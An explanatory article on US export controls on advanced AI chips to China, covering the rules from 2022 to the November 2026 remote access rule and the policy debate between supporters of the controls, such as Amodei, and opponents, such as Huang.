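# US export controls on AI chips and the dispute over national security and technology diffusion

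## AI chips and the US rules that govern their export

Since October 2022, US export controls have required companies to get a government licence before they send the most advanced AI chips, or many of the machines that make such chips, to China. An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU (graphics processing unit), is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is probably the best-known example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It has revised them every year since 2022, most recently in November 2026.

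The official reason for the controls is national security. When it revised them a year after their introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers to build AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The bureau hoped to limit the technology's use in weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Supporters think the controls preserve an American lead in a technology with military uses. Critics object that they give away a large market, that "security" has come to cover plain economic rivalry, or that they keep poorer countries dependent on American suppliers. Much of this argument depends on what exactly the United States restricts, and the rules have changed so often that people who disagree are sometimes talking about different ones.

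### What an AI chip does

Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices) and adding up the results. Companies first sold GPUs for graphics and gaming, but the chips also suit AI because they have thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. A central processor, the kind that runs a laptop's operating system, is instead good at doing many different tasks one after another.

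Nvidia has since deliberately adapted the design for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic. A first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Nvidia also designed its chips to work with shorter, less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs less circuitry, and AI models mostly tolerate the rounding, so later chips added support for 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.

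A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Data-centre GPUs therefore sit beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the capacity and bandwidth of their memory took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

The shortfall matters most for running a model. To produce each new piece of text, the chip has to read through the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), but it does little arithmetic with each one. Training reuses each parameter many more times once the chip has fetched it, so it depends more on arithmetic speed. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and very good memory can therefore be a poor choice for training but a decent one for serving users. The US rules took some years to reflect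 this difference.

### Why so few firms can make one

Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software that programmers use to run them, but it owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips, and for recent generations it has used a manufacturing process tailored to Nvidia's designs. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns onto silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

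None of these steps is easy to copy. Nvidia's chips have grown to about the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. Since 2024 the company has exceeded that limit by joining two pieces of silicon with a very fast link, which requires advanced packaging as well as advanced printing. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chip of each year from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and found that Nvidia's lead was narrowing, though not enough to shift the market much. But rival designers also need a manufacturer, and TSMC makes AMD's AI chips as well as Nvidia's.

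The supply of H100s depends on so few companies that a government can influence all of it by influencing four or five of them. If a hundred firms could make the chip, licensing its export would be nearly hopeless. Most of the companies are foreign, which makes control harder for the United States. TSMC, ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix are not subject to the Commerce Department's authority in the ordinary way, and US law reaches them, to the extent it does, through their use of American technology.

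### Licences, lists and foreign factories

An export licence is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular buyer. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The requirement can also apply to a shipment from one foreign country to another (a re-export) and to a handover within a foreign country (an in-country transfer).

BIS announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, it expects to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant supplies a reason to approve. Newspapers often write that the United States "bans" the sale of its best chips to China, but the law is usually a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. For most sellers the effect is the same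 as a ban, but officials can loosen the presumption without removing the requirement.

The chip rules usually apply to Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that it regards as a risk. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods that an unlisted one could buy freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed firms, but it suspended the extension within weeks. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, unless BIS prolongs it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

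The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI chip in Shenzhen and pays TSMC to fabricate it in Taiwan. No American company is party to the sale, and the chip never enters the United States. But TSMC's factory uses American equipment, and the designers probably used American software. The US government therefore treats the chip as a direct product of American technology, and if the chip is powerful enough, TSMC needs an American licence to ship it.

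Under an older test, a foreign product comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, often 25 per cent. Products below this "de minimis" level are generally exempt.

### How the law measures a chip

BIS needs some way to separate an H100 from the processor in a games console. Its main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

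An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

The formula includes bit length because a chip does short operations faster than long ones. At 16 bits the H100 performs roughly half as many operations, about 990 trillion, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives nearly the same score. Without the multiplication, a chip would look twice as powerful when its speed was quoted at half the bit length. The legal measure excludes a higher figure in Nvidia's brochures, double the 1,979, which assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip.

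TPP does not take memory into account. Since October 2023, a lower band of controls has started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips the size of Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia kept the H20 below that threshold, at less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but gave it slightly faster memory than the H100. Memory speed is the main factor in how quickly a chip can read through a model's parameters again and again, which it must do to run the model. The H20 would therefore have been a poor substitute for a Chinese company training a large model, but a much better one for a company running a finished model for millions of users.

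### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

Before October 2022, the United States mainly restricted sales to particular buyers, and a Chinese company that was not on a restricted list could generally order Nvidia's best products. BIS therefore had to guess which civilian purchases would end up serving the armed forces. The October 2022 rule applied to China as a whole. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips, and it restricted how American citizens and companies could help Chinese chip factories.

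The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the rule in quickly and took comments afterwards, which annoyed some in industry. One commenter asked for a delay before such rules take effect. BIS replied a year later that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Another commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

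Nvidia found the first gap in the 2022 rules, which controlled a chip only if it both reached 4,800 on the performance measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept its chips' computing performance but slowed the connection, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test. It also began to consider performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that buyers could not combine small, dense chips to match a restricted one. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin published that week by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS described the package as closing loopholes.

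Another loophole was that a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in another country and have the chips delivered there. From 17 November 2023, sellers therefore needed a licence for any buyer that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the buyer itself was located. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might travel, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there and a presumption of denial for China.

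By then China was trying to make its own AI chips, which required chip-making tools and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published on 5 December 2024, restricted both. BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory as a separate item, because a Chinese-designed processor without it would run into the memory problem described above. It also extended its controls to more of the chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so that a Chinese factory could not simply replace an American tool with a foreign one. The rule was the first in a series of new regulations that, according to Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), ran from the last weeks of the Biden administration into the early days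 of the second Trump administration.

The US issued two of its rules on AI chip exports a day apart in January 2025. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers of access, and controlled the export of the trained parameters of some advanced models. It was a response to the risk that chips could reach China through almost any country.

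The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), told chip fabricators and packaging companies how to check their customers. In 2024 investigators had found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei was on the Entity List and could not lawfully have ordered it. The rule relies mainly on another presumption, that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise, for instance because the designer is on an approved list. This makes the factory responsible for ruling out front companies, which the bureau would previously have had to discover.

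In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed at the time that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, and AMD disclosed that it covered the MI308, AMD's own chip for China. After two and a half years, the government had addressed the memory gap in TPP without changing the TPP formula.

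On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect two days later, and that a replacement would follow. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS also warned companies that day that using certain Huawei Ascend chips, in China or elsewhere, risked breaking US rules. The warning follows the logic of the foreign direct product rule. If someone made the chips unlawfully with American technology, anyone who later uses them is handling unlawful goods.

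The next rule loosened the controls, and it is the only one in the series that closed no gap in them. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some powerful chips, mainly Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has better memory. Morgan Lewis stresses in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that strict conditions applied and that the government raised tariffs on such chips at the same time. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips was 23.6 to 1 under the earlier rules and that the new policy could shrink it to 3.54 to 1. Their figure assumes that the chips actually reach buyers, which case-by-case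 review does not guarantee.

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) resolved confusion it had created about whether chip sales to Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China still needed a licence. The requirement dated from November 2023. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, from its original section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which gave sellers some reason to doubt that the older requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still stood because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using chips they already had "until further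 notice".

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Each of these rules concerned who received a chip, so a company in Shanghai could still rent one in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia without a licence. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. On this reading, the chip is not exported because only data crosses a border.

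Members of Congress had complained for some time that the export controls did not cover remote access to AI chips, and the House passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler to include it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the new rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned and on the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia that was to include a meeting with Xi Jinping. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

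Its authorship was unusual. BIS's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he or she had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. ("Super intelligence" is simply the official wording for AI since an executive order replaced the older term.)

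The licence requirement still applies to the hardware; the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate failure to look, so avoiding the question of who will rent the machines does not protect a supplier. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership or control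 behind them.

"Significant" has a number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the text, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate here means the chips' scores added together. At 15,832 for each H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

So about 760 H100s are enough, and fewer of Nvidia's newer GPUs are needed. If each GPU in a GB200 system does 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, again without counting skipped zeros, its TPP is 40,000, and 300 of them bring a data centre exactly to the threshold. Nvidia sells these GPUs in racks of 72, and each rack has a total TPP of 2,880,000, so the threshold is just over four racks, which would fit comfortably in one room.

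The threshold is also strict by the government's own earlier standards. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained an exception for small buyers, which Faegre Drinker (2025) put at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. That is more than twice the amount of compute that now triggers a licence when the user is Chinese. The comparison is limited, because the exception covered chips that a buyer would own and excluded Chinese-headquartered firms.

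An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. The count includes "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, even if the link is purely digital. A large cloud company could exceed the threshold unexpectedly, since cloud companies typically run many sites as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

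The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese firms above the threshold, the owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use, even if that party had no role in the original export. The de minimis exception does not remove this requirement, because a covered American chip stays under control after someone has built it into a foreign server. In practice this comes close to licensing the rental, although legally the rules still control goods.

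Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which is vague but would be serious for a business that has to replace its chips every few years. BIS will review applications case by case, a softer standard than a presumption of denial. It has also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user, because it considers them a lesser threat. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips to recommend products, but it is unclear how BIS will verify that it uses them only for that, since the same hardware could train a language model.

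Another part of the rule depends on the destination rather than the customer. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips could reach a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if someone files monthly reports on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without a licence for its chips, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS can add countries to the list. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

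The rule also tightened the January 2025 checks on chip factories. Designers based in, or owned from, countries to which AI chip exports need a licence now have fewer ways to persuade a factory that their product is not a controlled chip. The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS stopped defending it. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau that need controlled chips to develop or manufacture such hardware.

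The text makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion would presumably object more strongly. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the firm suggests that companies comment on the 12,000,000 figure and the method of adding up linked sites.

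## The case for denying China computing power

Three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips. Under its earlier "sliding scale" approach to export controls, it only had to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Sullivan said that year's sanctions on Russia had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers, and he concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and gradually weaken its forces, as well as keep a technology out of its hands.

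Sullivan gave only part of the argument. Officials, AI executives and think tanks have since supplied the rest, and together their case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will matter a great deal to military and intelligence power.
2. The most capable AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, or compute.
3. The best chips come from a few suppliers that the United States and its allies can control.
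4. China cannot replace those suppliers soon.
5. A lead gained now is worth what the controls cost.

The case needs all five. A person can accept the first four and still think the price too high.

### Why supporters accept the premises

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. A year later BIS put more emphasis on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, which it thought could help recognise targets and guide missiles. One commenter had objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that the most advanced ones, and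 the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* is probably the best-known defence of the link between AI and compute. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He published the essay in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent.

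Many people took R1 as proof that clever engineering could replace chips. Amodei replied that developers find efficiency gains all the time and spend the savings on better models. If a new technique doubles what every chip can achieve, a lab with 100,000 chips still has ten times as much effective compute as a lab with 10,000 once both know the technique. Amodei also doubted that DeepSeek's costs were surprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year, and he put DeepSeek's base model about a factor of two behind its American rivals on the scaling curve. Given both estimates, he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

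Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who wants to build international AI institutions on chip controls, acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that a failure of the scaling laws, large algorithmic improvements or advances in training across scattered sites would undermine the premise of this approach. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another weak point, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives it as one reason Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones. A shortage of compute may therefore keep a company from leading but still allow it to follow a few months behind.

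According to Belfield, many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59. Supporters of the chip controls also think that China lacks little besides computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that China had excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he therefore called compute China's "principal chokepoint". The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, predicted in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* that China would quickly overtake the United States if Washington dropped the controls, because Chinese companies face fewer obstacles to building data centres and power plants.

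Few supporters think China will depend on foreign chips forever. BIS said in 2023 that it had targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed but China did not make. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) accepts that Chinese chips will improve, but argues that controls can affect how fast, and that American chips will improve too. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030.

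Amodei's view of the costs depends on whether powerful AI arrives before China can make its own advanced chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, he raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If the controls delayed China's chip industry until 2035, the delay would be long enough if decisive AI arrived by 2030. If it arrived in 2040, the United States would have given up years of sales and China would have its own chips in time anyway. Someone who expects slow progress in AI can therefore agree with Amodei about chips and still oppose the controls.

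Companies told BIS they feared the controls would cost them revenue and provoke Chinese retaliation. BIS replied in 2023 that it took such concerns into account but that they could not deter it from protecting national security. It also denied that the controls were "protective trade measures".

### Three aims behind one policy

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel in April 2026 that the United States must maintain export controls to avoid "arm[ing] the enemy". He added that selling China the best chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). His remarks combine two different worries, arming an enemy and losing a race. Critics have noticed this shift between aims, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of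 Control* describes how an early concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into an effort to slow China down.

Supporters have at least three aims, and not all of them would justify blocking the same sales. For example, a Chinese online retailer with no known military ties might want to buy 20,000 H200 chips for its customer service.

Controls meant only to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces, intelligence services and weapons laboratories could allow sales to a Chinese retailer, but American officials doubt that anyone can make sure the chips stay with the retailer. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, and the Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2022 that this makes military uses harder to identify. The H200 rule of January 2026 is meant to preserve the distinction between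 civilian and military use by requiring a certificate that the chips will not serve military purposes. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called in a letter for rigorous enforcement of the rule, even if that ended H200 exports to China altogether. By June he was arguing more broadly, in a committee statement, that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad should never get advanced chips that its parent in China cannot buy, because Chinese companies everywhere are subject to the Communist Party's security laws.

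A military aim can therefore lead to a control on a whole country. But the controls succeed at that aim only if the Chinese armed forces have worse computing, and get new weapons later, than they otherwise would. They could easily fail, since a weapons laboratory can probably do a lot with a few thousand chips. Amodei does not believe that Washington ever designed the controls to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. If he is right, the controls may still achieve something else, but they are an unreliable way to keep chips from the Chinese military.

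Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" expresses a broader aim, to slow Chinese frontier AI as a whole. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), takes this view and describes the controls as being about AI rather than semiconductors. In its account, the controls and American investment are together meant to widen the absolute gap in compute. Under this aim, the retailer would get no chips, because its 20,000 would add to China's total and it could rent them to an AI lab. The same reasoning supports extending the controls to memory, chip-making tools and rented chips in other countries.

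Success then means a large enough gap in compute or model quality. Sullivan's formula doesn't specify a size, and any lead could have been larger, so it provides no clear test of success. *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, from the House Select Committee on China, describes his August 2025 plan to hold China's total AI compute to 10 per cent of America's while selling it chips slightly better than those it can mass-produce. That limit at least makes it possible to tell whether the policy has failed, but it lets China's compute grow in step with America's. If the United States goes from 100 units of compute to 300, China can go from 10 to 30 and stay within the limit, with three times as much compute to use for any purpose.

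Amodei says in a footnote that he does not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance. A limit on China's total compute seems unlikely to block military uses without also affecting those benefits, because Chinese hospitals and drug companies draw on the same supply of chips as its military.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls would also help gain time to make AI safe. If the two countries are level, he argued, neither can risk slowing down, and anyone who proposes a safety law in Washington will be told that China would jump ahead. With a two-year lead, American companies could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. The concern here is a Chinese lab with enough chips for frontier training, and a retailer's chatbot hardly matters. Amodei said that renting chips to such a lab is safer than selling them, because the owner can cut off access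 at once, though he wanted large-scale rental to stop eventually.

Whether the policy achieves this aim depends mostly on what happens in the United States. If American companies use their lead to race one another, the policy has failed by this standard, even if China is two years behind. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies but not two rival states. But Congress would have to pass that law, and export controls do not compel it to. He admitted that the whole approach "may be futile".

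### The argument from surveillance

Human rights have been part of the official case from the beginning. BIS wrote in 2022 that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights", and it gave promoting human rights as one reason for refusing licences. In 2023 it cited Xinjiang. It had already put the region's public security bureau and eighteen of the bureau's local branches on the Entity List in 2019 for their part in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

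The example is a little weak as support for controls on the best AI chips, because the police in Xinjiang built their system before the H100 existed. Supporters have a better argument about the future. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, a limit that powerful AI may remove. Feith fears that a government could combine data on people's voices, locations and purchases with their medical records to track or coerce them on a scale that earlier dictators could not.

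A police force that wanted this would mainly need to run trained models for an enormous number of people, so chips like the H20, which are better suited to running models than to training them, would matter a good deal. Telling buyers apart is difficult here too, because a company that sells software to the police may also sell it to shopping centres.

### Why supporters expect a delay

DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the first chip rule, and critics reasonably asked what the controls had achieved. Supporters answered that it was too early to tell. *The Rise of DeepSeek* (Heim, 2025) dates the real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023. Until then, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which was nearly as useful for training as the H100.

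Companies had also built up stocks of chips. DeepSeek bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, before the restrictions began, according to a commentary in The Wire China. Chips last for years, and a new rule does not take away the ones a company already has, so it constrains the company only once it needs more. Supporters expect that need to grow quickly. CSIS says OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and cites experts who think a single frontier model could require millions by 2030.

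Export controls can greatly widen the American lead in computing power even if Chinese labs keep all the chips they have. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. If an American lab has 150,000 chips and doubles its stock every year while DeepSeek can buy no more, the American lab will have 1.2 million after three years. It will then have 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek, up from three times as many.

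This calculation assumes that DeepSeek buys no more chips, which is doubtful. Amodei thought a million chips would be hard to smuggle. But in June 2026 Feith gave the Senate an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure is far above the tens of thousands Amodei was prepared to tolerate.

The argument that controls delay China's AI becomes unfalsifiable when it has no deadline, or when supporters extend the deadline every time someone finds a new loophole. Supporters can then credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind, and blame old stocks, smuggling, rented chips or distillation and call for tighter rules if the models keep up. Feith comes close to arguing this way when he treats Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs of a policy "that is biting". They show that Chinese companies want American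 chips, but companies would also complain about and try to evade a policy that slowed their AI by only a few weeks.

These explanations will weaken over time, however. Chips bought before October 2023 explain a good deal about a model released in January 2025, but would explain very little about one released at the end of 2027. Legal rental abroad should also explain much less after 17 February 2027, when existing data centres must have licences for their large Chinese customers.

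### Predictions with dates

Some supporters of the controls have made testable predictions. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also expected the controls to make the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the American labs "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. According to Quartz, a year later he still thought powerful AI could be one or two years away. His dates have hardly moved, so the end of 2027 is a fair time to check them.

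In May 2026, Anthropic made a more precise but conditional forecast. If the United States tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models, American AI could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China would not match that year's major advances until 2029 or 2030. Otherwise, Chinese models might be only a few months behind. Washington has since restricted remote access but still lets companies apply to sell H200s to China. The forecast is harder to test because Anthropic did not say which measures would be enough. If the gap is still a few months in 2028, the company could reply that the government had done only part of what it asked.

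Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. In a passage quoted on the industry forum SemiWiki, CSIS predicted that Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC would most likely stay at 7 nanometres, or a flawed 5-nanometre process, "for many years". Both processes are well behind TSMC's best, but the quoted forecast gives no date for when Huawei and SMIC might move beyond them.

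Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that would make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says this prediction should be "taken seriously". Ren and the American forecasters could all be right, since a country can make most of its own chips and still lack the best ones for AI.

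Amodei expects the critical period to end by 2030 at the latest. If no decisive AI system has appeared by then, his argument for ignoring China's long-term progress in chips will no longer hold, and the 10 to 15 years he expected that progress to take will be about a third to a half over.

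## The case for selling American chips to China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia from its founding until November 2026, agreed with Amodei that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but disagreed with him about how chip sales affect that lead. Huang thinks American companies have to win at every layer of the industry, from chips to applications, and that the government gives up one layer to protect another when it keeps Nvidia out of China.

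Some officials in the second Trump administration made much the same case. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defended the administration's decision in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. He thought the sales would help the United States compete abroad and stop Huawei from taking more of the world market, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). But he opposed selling China the best American chips, and called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Huang also wanted American labs to get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest products. The practical disagreement with supporters of the controls is therefore mostly about chips a generation or two old.

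### How CUDA could keep Chinese developers on American chips

Huang's argument relies on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on Nvidia's chips. Someone training a model usually works in a general framework such as PyTorch, where multiplying two matrices takes one line. CUDA sits beneath the framework and includes a programming language, a compiler and large libraries of ready-made routines, which turn that line into instructions for thousands of arithmetic units. Nvidia has been building CUDA since the 2000s and designed it only for its own chips.

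A rival chip needs its own version of this software, and Huawei's is called CANN. Ordinary code may move across without much trouble. But a leading lab also writes its own routines to get the most out of a particular chip. To switch chips, it has to rewrite those routines, test them and find any new bugs, and its engineers have to learn the new system.

In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China. He argued that as long as they use CUDA, the open-weight models they publish will run best on Nvidia's chips, so companies in India, Africa or the Middle East that adopt those models will have a reason to buy American hardware. If Chinese labs had to use Huawei's chips instead, their models would run best on those, and the same companies would have a reason to buy from Huawei.

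Patel doubted that the attachment was so strong. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Tesla and Apple sold a great deal in China, but strong Chinese competitors emerged anyway. Huang replied that switching chips takes a lot of work and that people do not change computing platforms the way they change cars. He is probably right about a small company that downloads a model and wants to run it the same day. But the big Chinese labs are more like Anthropic, with the money and engineers to support several kinds of chip, and Huang's argument depends on what those labs choose.

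Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, argued that American exports take revenue from companies like Huawei and so slow their technical progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A new chip also needs customers who will put up with its faults and report them. Few Chinese companies will do this for a domestic chip if they can buy Nvidia's products.

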